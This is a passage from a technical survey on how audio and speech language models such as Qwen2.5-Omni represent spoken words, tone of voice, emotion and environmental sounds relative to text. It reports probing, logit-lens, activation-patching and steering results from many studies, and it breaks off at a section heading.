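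A probe gave further evidence that the middle layers represent the content of speech about as well as that of text. A linear classifier predicted which of 34 subjects an exam question belonged to, using the question's average hidden state. At the input, it was right for 13% of spoken questions and 48% of written ones. By layer 10, it was right for 71% and 70%. The model had clearly extracted the subject from speech, though similar accuracy doesn't prove that the subject lies along the same directions in both modalities.

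The next measurement concerned the answer itself. Hsu and colleagues applied the logit lens to the last position of the prompt at every layer and converted the scores of the two possible answers into probabilities. The answer margin is the probability of the correct answer minus that of the wrong one, so it runs from −1 to 1. They averaged the difference between the text and speech margins over layers 23 to 28 and compared two groups of reasoning problems:

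contrast = mean(text margin − speech margin | only text correct) − mean(text margin − speech margin | only speech correct)

The first group had 233 problems and the second had 107, and the contrast was 0.365. In a smaller sample of problems that the model got right only from text, the late layers favoured the correct answer with text and the wrong one with speech. The spoken version had therefore changed the model's decision rather than only reducing its confidence.

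Some separation is unavoidable because the groups consist of problems that the model answered differently, and the last layers produce the answer. The contrast is therefore useful mainly for locating the difference, though the logit lens could miss an earlier disagreement that the output layer can't decode. The readout is least informative on truth chains, the puzzles with the largest accuracy gap, because the contrast there was positive when only the two candidate answers counted but very slightly negative over the whole vocabulary.

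The other models show that similarity and accuracy can come apart in both directions. LLaMA-Omni is a speech model built on Llama 3.1 8B.

| Model | Exam gap (points) | Reasoning gap (points) | CKA in the middle layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 3.3 | 12.8 | Clear band of high similarity |
| MiniCPM-o | 7.0 | 7.7 | Clear band of high similarity |
| LLaMA-Omni | About 58.8 | About 12.1 | High across most layers |
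| Qwen2-Audio | 43.1 | 2.2 | Very low |

LLaMA-Omni had the largest gap between written and spoken exam scores, despite CKA scores of 0.40 to 0.66 in most layers. Some of that gap probably reflects formatting, since in one sample the scoring program couldn't parse its answers to 114 of 300 spoken questions, compared with 16 written ones. In Qwen2-Audio, CKA stayed at or below 0.13 from layer 10 to layer 21 and rose only near the end. This fits Mousavi and colleagues' finding that the model's audio positions matched the right words best in the last layer. Qwen2-Audio's small reasoning gap isn't evidence that it uses speech like text, because its answers were close to guessing with text too.

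### Changing attention, length and statistics

Hsu and colleagues then intervened in Qwen2.5-Omni to look for a possible cause of the late disagreement. Just before answering, the model spreads its attention more widely over speech than over text. In the last six layers, it took 3.7 times as many positions to cover 90% of a typical head's attention when the question was spoken as when it was written.

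They sharpened this attention by raising each speech position's weight to the power 1/0.6, then rescaling the weights so that speech kept the same total attention. A 60:40 split between two positions becomes about 66:34. The input stays the same, so any change in the output must come from the altered attention. The model had to answer with the letter X or Y, and they varied which letter stood for which answer and which rule came first.

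In all four setups, sharpening attention in the last six layers widened the difference between the scores for X and Y, and spreading out the attention to written questions narrowed it. Sharpening attention in the middle layers had a clear effect in only one setup. Moving the sharpened weights to random positions did not reliably widen the difference in any setup.

This is causal evidence that late attention affects how strongly the model prefers one answer, but the preferred answer may be wrong. The model's choices also depended so much on the meaning assigned to each letter that Hsu and colleagues did not treat the change as an improvement. When they compared spoken problems that the model got right with those it got wrong, they found no clear difference in how widely attention was spread.

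They also tested whether shorter speech helps by playing the recordings 1.2 times faster at the same pitch, cutting out silences, or merging similar audio positions inside the model. The table gives results for all 1,000 reasoning problems, with the Whisper cascade for comparison.

| Change | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster playback | 151 | 129 | +2.2 |
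| Silences removed | 139 | 126 | +1.3 |
| Audio positions merged | 139 | 154 | −1.5 |
| Whisper transcript | 219 | 119 | +10.0 |

None of the three compression methods produced a net change in correct answers that was distinguishable from zero. With each method, the model corrected its answers to between 99 and 113 of the 233 problems that it had solved from text but not from speech, but it also got wrong between 126 and 154 problems that it had previously solved from speech. Many of the corrections may just be unstable answers that any disturbance would flip.

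Length can still matter. Repeating every word twice lowered accuracy from 62.4% to 56.2% on the written reasoning problems and from 73.9% to 67.4% on the exam. Repeated words are also unusual text, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of length. Ye and colleagues stretched a text model's input by interpolation and found that moderate stretching did much less harm than compression.

Finally, Hsu and colleagues tested the simplest geometric explanation, that speech vectors have the wrong average and spread, by shifting and rescaling them to match the mean and standard deviation of text vectors. Doing this at the input lowered accuracy on the reasoning problems from 62.3% to 46.8%, roughly the level of guessing, while doing it at the last layer gave 61.2%.

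In the worked example earlier, removing a constant shift made speech and text identical. Real speech vectors differ from text vectors in more than their average and scale, and the backbone's early layers have learned to process them as they are. Matching these statistics at the input disrupts that processing without turning the vectors into those of the corresponding words. Matching them at the last layer is too late to correct a decision that has already gone wrong. Xiang and colleagues got a similar result when they matched the lengths of speech vectors to those of text vectors. Neither test rules out a correction in the middle layers.

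### When speech does better

The written versions of all these problems contain everything needed to answer them. On MMSU, a test of spoken language understanding in which acoustic cues can matter, scores were 34.3 points higher from speech than from text. MiniCPM-o, for example, scored 95.0% from speech and 35.6% from text on reasoning about homophones.

Formatting accounts for part of speech's advantage over text. The scoring program couldn't parse 257 of Qwen2.5-Omni's 2,420 answers to the text version, compared with one for speech. Even if all 257 had been correct, text accuracy would have risen by only 11 points. MiniCPM-o had four unparsed text answers and still did much better with speech. The accuracy gap therefore measures how well speech substitutes for text when text is sufficient, and it isn't a general measure of how well a model uses sound.

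### Facts learned in writing

*Repairing Speech Access After Text Updates with Frozen Affine Fields* (Hsu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) gives stronger evidence that speech can resemble text without being used like it. The team trained Qwen2.5-Omni on 14,267 written questions and answers. The model then answered 91.9% of the questions correctly when they were written and 15.2% when a synthesizer read them aloud.

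The hidden states for spoken questions still resembled those for their written versions. After subtracting each modality's average, the researchers searched 600 written questions for the closest match to each spoken one. The match was correct 50.3% of the time, compared with 0.17% by chance. Many spoken questions could therefore be matched to their written versions even though the model didn't answer them correctly.

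With the model's weights frozen, adding a learned correction to one hidden state recovered a substantial part of the missing accuracy, including on questions the researchers hadn't used to fit the correction. A single vector shared by all questions did about as well as adjusting the correction for each question. A shared vector can't contain the answers to unseen questions, so the knowledge must have come from the model. This supports the view that the model has a common store of facts for speech and text, but retrieves them less reliably when a question is spoken.

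The failure may be this large partly because training used the written questions themselves, which could have tied the answers to their exact wording. Testing paraphrases and translations would show how much of the loss is specific to speech.

*Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* (2026) studies SpiritLM, a model that interleaves speech and text. With written prompts, hidden states around the subject of a fact had strong causal effects on the answer, as in the original text model. Spoken prompts activated the same mechanisms much less readily. It is unclear whether this difference came from noise in the experiment or a poor mapping between speech and text tokens.

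### Which positions and layers carry sound into the answer

A spoken question can go wrong at the audio positions themselves or on the way from there to the answer. Chen, Huang and Lee (2026), in *Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models*, traced that route with activation patching. They ran five models on a recording with a written question about it, such as which language the speaker was using, and then replaced the recording with silence. Into the silent run they copied hidden states from the text positions of the original run and measured how much of the correct answer's probability came back:

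recovery = (P(patched) − P(silent)) / (P(original) − P(silent))

A recovery near 1 means that the copied states already contained what the model needed from the recording.

Sound information enters the text positions at different depths in different models. When all text positions were patched at one layer, recovery rose gradually in two versions of DeSTA, an audio model, and levelled off after about layer 15. In Voxtral, recovery peaked earlier for several properties. In two Qwen audio models, it stayed near zero through the early layers and rose sharply only between about layers 18 and 31.

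Chen and colleagues infer that the Qwen models process sound and text separately for most of their depth. The experiment can't fully establish this, because it measures when information moves from audio positions to text positions, and the backbone may convert sound into text-like states at the audio positions long before that.

When Chen and colleagues patched one position at a time, the last one had the largest effect. This is partly a result of the method, since the model computes its answer from that position. The smaller effects at the words for the answer options are more informative, because they suggest that reading an option can lead the model to retrieve relevant sound. Chen and colleagues note that studies of vision-language models found a similar bottleneck at the last position, so it may be a general property of transformers.

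The route from audio to answer also depends on the task. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct or Mediated?*, blocked attention between groups of positions, five layers at a time, in four newer models. Transcription worsened most when the answer could not attend directly to the audio positions. For questions about audio, blocking the path from the audio to the prompt or from the prompt to the answer usually did more harm. The information needed to answer the question appears to move from the audio to the prompt, mostly in earlier layers, and then to the answer in later layers.

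The two kinds of task also differed in how easily the models failed at them. When Zhang and colleagues joined two recordings end to end, transcription errors rose by at most 1.3 points. Three of the models named single spoken command words with 95 to 98% accuracy but scored only 41 to 56% on questions about two joined words. Those questions were harder, since some were about order or position. Yet a linear probe could identify the words from these models' hidden states for the prompt 80 to 87% of the time. The fourth model, Qwen3-Omni, answered 89% of the questions correctly, although the probe's accuracy on it was slightly lower, at 78%. Probe accuracy is evidently a poor guide to whether a model uses the words.

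Despite this shared bottleneck, audio positions differ from image positions in one respect. Developers often save computation by dropping image positions after the first few layers, with little loss in performance. According to *Audio Token Attention Is Predictable Before the Language Model Runs* (2026), this doesn't carry over to audio, where attention in those layers only weakly predicts which positions matter across all layers (rank correlation 0.39).

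### Sound that the model should ignore

Irrelevant audio can also change a model's answers. In *Selective Listening*, Sun, Xu and Dou (2026) gave models written exam questions together with unrelated environmental sounds or speech. On one exam, the environmental sounds changed 16% of Qwen2.5-Omni's answers, and the speech changed 19%. Accuracy with the environmental sounds was 67.6%, compared with 67.4% without audio, because gains and losses nearly cancelled out, so accuracy alone can fail to reflect large changes in a model's answers.

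The rate was around 40% for Phi-4-Multimodal and Voxtral. Voxtral's figure is somewhat too high because the researchers sampled its answers with some randomness, so a few would have changed even without any sound.

Sun and colleagues looked for a place where they could limit this influence. Copying a single hidden state didn't reliably reproduce it, but scaling down the output of one late layer in the audio encoder, before the sound reaches the backbone, reduced it. In Qwen2.5-Omni this was layer 26 of 32, and reducing its output to a quarter cut the share of changed answers from 16% to 13% for environmental sounds. The effective layers in Phi-4 and Voxtral were also near the end of the encoder.

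Most of the changed answers remained, so adjusting the encoder layer helps, but the layer isn't the only cause. Applying the same reduction during transcription raised Qwen2.5-Omni's word error rate from 17.7% to 98.6%. At least in these models, unwanted influence and useful speech therefore pass through the same part of the encoder. The proposed solution applies the reduction only when the instruction doesn't ask for audio.

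### Does the accuracy gap count against shared features?

Text models also answer less accurately in some languages than in others, even where their hidden states for those languages are very similar. In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-2 and BLOOM the same factual questions in different languages. Cosine similarity between the hidden states for the English and other versions peaked at about 0.8 in the middle layers. When they asked Llama-2 in Chinese for the capital of Canada, "Ottawa" appeared in the middle layers, but the model answered "Toronto" in Chinese. *PolyFact* (2026) describes the same kind of failure with "London" and the Spanish "Londres", and reports that further training reduced it.

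If an accuracy gap refuted shared features, it would refute them for written languages too. But the gap between speech and text must have at least a partly different cause. In these examples, the model finds the answer but fails to express it in the required language. The speech models in Hsu and colleagues' tests answered both spoken and written English questions in written English, so they didn't have to convert the answer into another language. A closer parallel is the other failure that *Paths Not Taken* (2025) identifies in multilingual models, where the correct English answer never forms.

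Unequal training could cause that failure in both cases. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have been trained less on reasoning from speech than from text, and that separating this from the effects of the speech format would require models trained on matched data. If so, spoken English would resemble a language for which a model's training data included plenty of text but few reasoning problems.

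Greater similarity also seems to help, though it isn't sufficient. Xiang and colleagues found smaller accuracy gaps where speech and text matched more closely. *Closing the Modality Reasoning Gap for Speech Large Language Models* (2026) describes training that rewards both similar hidden states and matching answers, which significantly narrows the gap. Because the training uses both rewards, the overall result doesn't isolate the effect of similarity, but Ye and colleagues improved spoken answers with a similarity reward at a single layer.

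The gap is therefore strong evidence against speech becoming interchangeable with text once it reaches a shared space, but much weaker evidence against the existence of shared features. Qwen2.5-Omni navigated equally well from speech and text, and a small correction let it answer spoken questions using facts it had learned only in writing. Both results would be hard to explain if the model processed speech and text entirely separately.

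## Speaker, tone and emotion in the model's representations

Paralinguistic information, such as the anger in the passenger's voice, is harder to place than her words or the rumble of the train. It has no written form of its own, but it accompanies words that do, and English can name it. The name doesn't fully describe the tone, since "angry" covers both quiet and shouted anger, which sound quite different.

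A model could represent anger in a voice in two ways. An angry voice could push the hidden state along the same direction as the written word "angry", which would make that direction a shared feature. Or the model could keep pitch, loudness and pace in separate directions and convert them into a word only when a question requires one. Either way, the model could correctly name the tone, so a correct answer doesn't show which one it uses. A correct answer may not show that the model used the voice at all, because people usually say angry things angrily, and a model that uses only the words will often name the right tone.

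### Following an attribute through the layers

*AudioLens* (Yang, Ho and colleagues, June 2025) applied the logit lens to the audio models DeSTA2, Qwen-Audio-Chat and Qwen2-Audio. It used 500 recordings for each of four attributes: the speaker's gender, the speaker's emotion, the language spoken and the animal making a sound. Each prompt ended in an unfinished sentence such as "The speaker's emotion is". Each layer's information score is the share of recordings for which the hidden state at "is" favours the correct label over the other possible labels. At the last layer, this score equals the model's accuracy.

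Scores generally rose with depth but dropped sharply at some layers, and usually recovered later. For recordings that the model went on to label correctly, the score mostly kept rising. For the others, it peaked partway and then declined. The definition guarantees a final score of 100% for right answers and 0% for wrong ones, but the peak suggests that a model sometimes represents the right label partway through and then loses it. When the researchers took DeSTA2's hidden state from the peak layer and added it back five layers later, accuracy on animals rose by 16.3% in relative terms at the best strength they tried.

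They also estimated the layer at which each model resolves each attribute, by averaging the layer numbers with more weight on layers that scored well above chance. In Qwen2-Audio, this critical layer was 24.4 for gender and 29.9 for emotion, with accuracies of 86% and 64% respectively. Across attributes and prompts, DeSTA2 tended to be more accurate when it resolved the attribute in an earlier layer (correlation −0.75). In the two Qwen models, this correlation was significant only when gender was excluded (−0.92 and −0.88).

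Yang, Ho and colleagues suggest that resolving an attribute early leaves more layers to refine the answer. But with gender excluded, each correlation rests on only three attributes, each tested with three prompts. A difficult attribute may also take longer to rise above chance, so difficulty could explain both the late resolution and the errors.

The models seem to retrieve the attribute from the audio when they have to name it, though Zhang and colleagues found that newer models rely more on a route through the prompt. In the last few layers, scores were usually lower at the word "emotion" than at "is", and they fell in most cases when "is" could not attend to the audio positions. The label "angry" therefore becomes readable where the model has to answer, but this doesn't establish whether the audio positions themselves lie close to the written word.

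### Decodable but often unused

In *Heard but Not Heeded*, Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026) traced information about speaking style from the encoder to the model's answer. They used recordings of the same sentences in seven styles, including happy, sad, laughing and whispered, so the words couldn't reveal the style. They trained probes on three speakers and tested them on a fourth, then asked the models to describe the tone. The table gives accuracy in percent, with chance at about 14.

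| | Qwen2-Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, best encoder layer | 82 | 85 |
| Probe, last backbone layer | 79 | 74 |
| Model's description, all styles | 20 | 54 |
| Model's description, sad speech | 4 | 30 |
| Model's description, whispered speech | 1 | 94 |

Qwen2-Audio kept slightly more information about speaking style through to its last layer than Qwen2.5-Omni did, but used far less of it. When speakers said "Go to hell!" in seven styles, Qwen2-Audio described the tone as angry or disgusted for six of them. Koduru and colleagues attribute Qwen2.5-Omni's advantage to its training in producing speech, but the two models also have different adapters.

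The probes had an easier task than the models because the probes learned the seven labels from examples. Qwen2.5-Omni sometimes labeled sad speech "sleepy", which counted as an error although it fits the low energy of the voice. Such a mismatch in labels can't explain Qwen2-Audio's poor result on whispering, because the prompt listed whispering as a possible answer.

*Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict these results. It also probed Qwen2.5-Omni, along with Kimi-Audio. Probe accuracy for age, gender and emotion was high up to layer 6, dropped at layer 7 and ended near chance. There were only 100 recordings per class, so the probes may have missed information that more training data would reveal. Whispering and laughter may also be easier to detect than ordinary emotions. In both studies, the information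 becomes harder to read in Qwen2.5-Omni's later layers, but the evidence that it disappears is weak.

### Setting the voice against the words

*Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, October 2025) tested five audio models on recordings in which words and voice agreed, disagreed or gave unequal information. In the condition that best isolated tone of voice, actors read neutral sentences such as "It's eleven o'clock" with different emotions. Accuracy ranged from 16.5% to 34.9%, compared with 12.5% for guessing, and the models chose "neutral" disproportionately often. Adding the transcript to the recording lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy from 34.0% to 19.8% but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 34.9% to 41.7%.

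For direct conflict, Chen, Guo and colleagues used sarcastic clips from television. With audio alone, none of the five models reached 39%, the score for always choosing the most common emotion. The models mostly answered "ridicule" or "frustration", whatever the speaker's specific emotion. They may have detected the mismatch, as the researchers conclude, but a sarcastic line can also be recognised from its wording. Each clip had different words, so this condition can't separate the two explanations.

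*When Vocal Tone and Literal Meaning Diverge* (Chen, Ho and colleagues, August 2026) is a larger study that varied words and voice independently. It used a synthesizer to clone emotional voices and read positive, neutral and negative sentences in them. The models had to name both the emotion of the voice and the sentiment of the words. The table gives the percentage of clips for which they got both right.

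| Voice | Words | Qwen2-Audio | Kimi-Audio | Audio Flamingo 3 | GPT-audio-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | Positive | 16 | 10 | 70 | 52 |
| Sad | Positive | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Angry | Positive | 2 | 27 | 44 | 0 |
| Sad | Negative | 17 | 30 | 16 | 12 |
| Angry | Negative | 88 | 74 | 88 | 51 |

The models were much worse at recognizing anger in the same voices when the words were positive, so the words were determining their answers. Some of the voices were ambiguous, since a majority of three human listeners chose the intended emotion for only 64.6% of a sample, but that can't explain why the results depend so strongly on the words.

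Probes were again more accurate than the models' own answers. In the last backbone layer, they identified the emotion of the voice 59% of the time in Qwen2-Audio and about 67% of the time in the other two open models, whose own answers were right 36 to 43% of the time. The sentiment of the words became easier to decode in deeper layers, with accuracy rising above 85%.

After fine-tuning on this kind of speech, the open models named the voice's emotion correctly 75 to 78% of the time. They did better than the human listeners, which suggests that the models partly learned patterns specific to the synthesizer. On other recordings, two of the models improved by only 1 to 6 points and the third got worse.

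Some of the dependence on words may begin before the backbone. *Robust Speech Emotion Recognition under Tone-Word Conflict* (2026) describes a similar weakness in emotion recognisers that use the outputs of audio encoders, including Whisper's. Most of the models in these studies date from 2024 and 2025, so the size of the effect may differ in the strongest current systems.

### Stress and accent

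Stressing a different word can change what a sentence implies. "I didn't take *your* book" suggests the speaker took someone else's, while "I didn't take your *book*" suggests the speaker took something else. For *StressTest*, Yosha, Maimon and Adi (2025) recorded an actor reading such sentences with different stress and asked models to choose between two meanings. Human listeners were right 92.6% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 77.5%. Several open models scored close to chance, including Qwen2-Audio at 53.2%.

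Not all of these errors come from failing to detect the stress. Yosha and colleagues also tested text models on transcripts with the stressed words marked. GPT-4o scored 86.2%, but Qwen-7B-Chat, from the family that supplied Qwen2-Audio's backbone, scored only 61.4%. A speech model with a similar backbone would struggle with these questions even if it detected every stressed word.

Existing models also detect stress poorly, with an F1 score of at most 48.5 out of 100 when asked to pick out the stressed words from a correct transcript. Fine-tuning Qwen2-Audio on about 17,000 synthetic recordings raised its accuracy on the meaning questions to 86.2%. The recordings therefore contain enough information to answer the questions, but this behavioural test can't establish whether the original model's hidden states already represented the stress.

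There is even less evidence on accent. *AudioLens* covers which language a person speaks, not their accent. Koduru and colleagues explicitly exclude accent and speaker identity, so their results on speaking style shouldn't be extended to either.

### Cheerful words in a sad voice

Suppose the passenger reads a message and says "What wonderful news" slowly, in a low, flat voice. Judging by the probes, a Whisper-based encoder would probably pass on both the words and the sadness. Its output for "wonderful" would encode the word along with traces of pitch and pace.

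If the backbone then forms a latent transcription, the logit lens might find "what", "wonderful" and "news" at a few of the audio positions. This transcription would keep the words, their rough order and their positive meaning, but lose the low pitch and flat delivery. It also wouldn't record that a drawn-out "wonderful" takes up more audio positions than a quick one. In the interleaved models of *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text*, some of the sadness would be lost earlier, because their speech units mostly capture speech sounds.

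The transcription is enough to answer "Is the news good?", but a cascade that receives only these words would probably answer "happy" when asked "How does she feel?" A speech model still has information about the voice in its hidden states and could give a better answer. However, the models that Chen, Ho and colleagues tested almost never combined "sad" with "positive".

The model could also preserve the sadness in a text-like form without using the word "sad". *Is Text All You Need?* (2026) examines a speech model whose adapter represents sound through a selection of text tokens. A probe given only the counts of the selected tokens identified the speaker's emotion in 63.3% of recordings, compared with 57.6% for a probe on averaged Whisper states. But names of emotions made up 0.08% of the selections, and the most frequent tokens were unrelated fragments of words. Closeness to text tokens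 therefore does not guarantee that the model connects a sad tone to the concept of sadness.

### A named concept or separate directions?

The most direct evidence of sharing comes from Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*. They trained a probe to recognise five emotions from Qwen2.5-Omni's representations of speech recordings, then applied it unchanged to those of written text. It was right 55.8% of the time, compared with 20% by chance, so emotion in speech and in text must share some directions. A probe trained on images did just as well on text, at 56.8%, so by this measure speech is no closer to text than images are.

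The overlap was mainly along two broad dimensions: valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how intense it is). When the researchers removed both, transfer between modalities fell to 17.6%. The model seems to share broad qualities such as "unpleasant and calm" between speech and text more than specific emotions such as "sad". The evidence is limited because each emotion had only 25 examples per modality and the pattern only partly held in Phi-4-Multimodal. If the recordings contained emotional words, the probe could also have learned from those.

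Wang, Dang and colleagues then added emotion directions to the hidden states while the model was writing. The joy direction made its text much more joyful, but they had computed the directions from text, speech and images together, so the result doesn't show that a direction computed from speech alone would work. Adding a direction only at layer 27, where probes transferred to text best, had no more effect than adding a random one. The layer where emotion is easiest to read may therefore have little influence on what the model writes.

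Research on generated speech also points to broad dimensions. Kuli (2026), in *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, computed emotion directions for Moshi, a model that listens and speaks at the same time, by subtracting its average state for neutral speech from its average state for emotional speech. Kuli then compared directions from different groups of speakers to check how distinct the emotions were. The angry direction had a cosine of 0.65 with the other group's angry direction and 0.60 with the surprise direction. Happy and surprise were just as hard to separate, while sad was clearly distinct.

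When Kuli added these directions while Moshi spoke fixed sentences, an emotion classifier labeled speech produced with the angry direction as happy more often than angry. The sad direction worked as intended. Probes still distinguished angry, happy and surprised states 68% of the time, against 33% by chance, so Moshi represents more detail than a single average direction captures. About a third of the apparent similarity between emotions came from using the same speakers, so emotion and speaker identity are also partly mixed.

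A test of speakers' ages is the closest counterpart to the semantic hub test, and its result is evidence against a concept of age shared between voice and words. Yang, Wang and colleagues synthesized questions that began with a stated age, all in one voice. From layer 7, the hidden states for "I'm six years old" and "I'm thirty years old" moved apart, while those for six and seven stayed close, so the models evidently distinguished children from adults. When a child's voice and an adult's voice asked the same question without stating an age, the hidden states became more similar over those layers. Cosine similarity could miss a small direction for age, but the voice clearly didn't affect the hidden states in the same way as the words.

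This evidence suggests that models hold tone mostly in acoustic directions that overlap with text along valence and arousal, and that they convert it into a specific word mainly when asked. The evidence that models encode more tone than they use is fairly strong, because several studies with controlled wording support it. The evidence on how tone relates to the written word for it is much weaker and comes largely from Qwen2.5-Omni. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Across Speech and Faces*, found emotion neurons that voices and faces partly share, but that comparison doesn't involve text.

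A better test would adapt a method that *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) describes for pictures of faces. The method adds an emotion vector at every image position and measures whether the model then favours that emotion over competing emotions. For speech, researchers could take the "sad" vector from written text and subtract it at the audio positions of "What wonderful news" spoken in a sad voice. If the model no longer identified the speaker as sad but still understood the words, the voice and the written word would share a feature that the model uses.

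## Sounds that are not speech

The rumble of the train has no transcript, unlike the passenger's words, so the sound and the written word "train" can match only through their meaning. A model could learn this match from captioned recordings. Part of it might exist before that training, because people write a great deal about how things sound.

### Linking separately trained models

Ngo and Kim (2024), in *What Do Language Models Hear?*, looked for such a match between text-only language models and audio models that had no training in common with them. They put a phrase such as "the sound of bass guitar" through a language model and averaged the vectors for the object's name, which gave a text vector *t*. An audio model turned a recording of a bass guitar into a sound vector *s*. A linear probe then learned two matrices, W₁ and W₂, that project both vectors into one space, where their similarity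 is

sim(*t*, *s*) = cos(W₁*t*, W₂*s*).

Training raised this score for matching pairs and lowered it for mismatched ones. A probe can memorise the pairs it learns from, so Ngo and Kim tested it on classes of sound it had not been trained on. They took the 100 most common classes in FSD50K, a collection of about 50,000 labelled clips, trained the probe on 70 and tested it on the other 30, repeating this with five random splits. For each test clip, the probe ranked 144 class names, so a random ranking would put the right name in the top three 2.08% of the time. The table gives averages over ten language models.

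| Audio model | What it learned from | Right name in the top three (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PANN | Labelled sounds | 5 |
| AudioMAE | Sounds without labels | 8 |
| AudioMAE, fine-tuned | The same sounds, then their labels | 11 |
| PaSST | Labelled images, then labelled sounds | 20 |

When Ngo and Kim shuffled the text vectors among the names, accuracy fell to between 1 and 4%, so the language models and the audio models must arrange objects in partly similar ways. Human voices and musical instruments carried over best to the new classes.

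The match is loose, however. In the best combination, GPT-2 XL with PaSST, the right name was in the top three for 25% of clips but came first for only 4%. In one split, the probe ranked "bass drum" in the top three for 91% of bass drum clips but first for 2%. It probably placed similar classes from its training, such as "drum kit" and "snare drum", above "bass drum", which it had not been trained on.

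PaSST's high score is also weaker evidence because its training included labels from FSD50K, so it had already learned human categories for the sounds that were new to the probe. AudioMAE trained without labels is the cleaner test, and it scored 8%, about four times chance.

It is also unclear how much of the match concerns sound. GloVe, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector based on the words around it, reached 20 to 21% with PaSST, close to the 24% of the much larger LLaMA-7B. A probe could reach these scores using information that groups guitars with other guitars, without any information about how a guitar sounds.

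In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) found that a prompt can bring out more of this knowledge. They gave text-only Qwen3 models captions of sounds and prompted the models to imagine hearing each sound. For every caption, they counted how many of its nearest neighbours in the language model were also neighbours of the matching recording in BEATs, an audio encoder. The overlap increased after the model had written 128 tokens about the sound, and decreased when they prompted it to imagine seeing the scene instead. The prompt did not increase the overlap before the model had written anything. Removing the sensory words from the generated text lowered the overlap, so the description itself accounts for much of the effect.

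Overlap was lower for sound than for images. Wang and colleagues suggest that BEATs learns low-level patterns such as rhythm and timbre, which correspond less directly to words. Versions of BEATs that were also trained on labels matched the text models much better, as did the fine-tuned AudioMAE in Ngo and Kim's test. In both studies, sound was closer to text when the audio model had learned the categories people use for sounds.

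In *How Auditory Knowledge in LLM Backbones Shapes Audio Language Models*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested whether knowledge from text helps once a model receives real audio. They connected eight text models to the same Whisper encoder and trained only the adapter, on 877 hours of speech, sound and music. Text models that had done better on written questions about sound also did better with recordings, with correlations from 0.71 to 0.82. Some of this may just reflect general ability.

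The correlation was strong for speech (0.81) and weaker for other sounds and music. Lu and colleagues attribute the weaker correlations to the audio components, which were trained on less data from those domains. Whisper's weakness on environmental sounds may also have kept the backbones from using their existing knowledge.

### Clips and labels in SALMONN

Wu and colleagues tested SALMONN, a single model that receives both sound and text. They gave it 1,000 ten-second clips from VGGSound, a collection with labels such as "duck quacking" and "playing cello", and compared the hidden states for each clip with those for its label. In the intermediate layers, matching pairs were more similar than non-matching ones. The logit lens also gave more probability to the words of the right label than to those of an unrelated label. Since SALMONN's audio positions don't correspond to labelled parts of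 a clip, this test could only average over the whole clip.

SALMONN was trained to caption sounds, so some match between clips and labels is expected. But its training did not directly reward similar hidden states.

The steering experiment is more informative. Wu and colleagues played 1,000 animal sounds to SALMONN and asked, "Is this animal a mammal?" At layer 13, they added the output vector of a different animal's name and subtracted that of the correct one. For a cat, for example, they might add "duck" and subtract "cat". The stronger this intervention was, the more likely the model was to answer no. Adding mammal names also made it more likely to answer yes for non-mammals. The model didn't have to output the added name, so it must have used the name to infer whether the animal was a mammal.

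The later layers can evidently use the direction of an English word while the model answers a question about a sound. The experiment doesn't show that the meow had already moved the hidden state along the "cat" direction, because the added vector came entirely from text. Subtracting "cat" alone would test this more directly. Replacing "cat" with "dog" would be a useful control, since it should leave the answer unchanged.

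The clips were sounds paired with short labels, not spoken sentences paired with transcripts, so these results aren't evidence about speech. They suggest that SALMONN relates a quack to the word "duck", but they can't show that it treats spoken English like another language.

### Readable concepts in Qwen3-Omni

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues argued in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that a language model keeps a small set of representations that can be read out as words. These are concentrated in the middle layers, and the model uses them for reasoning and passes them to later processing. Gurnee and colleagues call this set a global workspace, a term from theories of consciousness. They divide a model into an early "sensory" band, a middle "workspace" band from about 35 to 80% of its depth, and a late "motor" band that prepares the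 output. They studied text, code and images, but not audio.

In *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the same structure in Qwen3-Omni, whose backbone has 48 layers. They use "workspace" only in a functional sense and make no claim about experience. Their method resembles that of Yang and colleagues in *AudioLens*, but they applied the logit lens at the audio positions and added a control for the words in the question.

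The test used 140 clips with multiple-choice questions, 83 about sounds and 57 about speech. For each answer option, Fan and colleagues took the best rank its first token reached at any audio position in layers 17 to 38. They counted the option with the best rank as the readout's answer. They then kept the questions and options but replaced each recording with silence or with another recording of the same category. The table gives the readout's accuracy in percent, balanced so that always picking the same option would score 25.

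| Band | Real clip | Mismatched clip | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early layers | 41.0 | 31.8 | 38.0 |
| Middle layers | 40.0 | 32.2 | 21.8 |
| Late layers | 48.9 | 26.3 | 34.7 |

In the middle layers, the real clip beat both the mismatched clip and silence by margins that chance is unlikely to explain. The mismatched clip is the fairer comparison, because silence filled fewer audio positions and so gave each word fewer chances to rank highly. At least part of the readout therefore comes from the sound. In a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Omni, the gap between real audio and silence was also small in the early layers and large in the middle ones.

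The case for a special middle band is weaker. Accuracy with the real clip was no higher there than in the early layers, and its lead over silence came from a drop in the score for silence. The real clip beat the mismatched one by 9.2 points in the early layers, 7.8 in the middle and 22.6 in the late ones. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the signal keeps growing towards the output. They argue only that it is most clearly separated from a general preference for certain answers in the middle band. That preference can't come from the answer options, because the audio precedes the question and its positions have no access to later text. It probably reflects words that the logit lens ranks highly whatever the input.

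Choosing the right option is also much easier than ranking the right word first among all tokens. With the real clip, the median rank of the correct answer was 2,297 out of about 152,000 tokens, compared with 5,040 with the mismatched clip and 26,241 with silence. Even with the real clip, the correct answer was usually not among the top few words.

### Where the sound affects the answer

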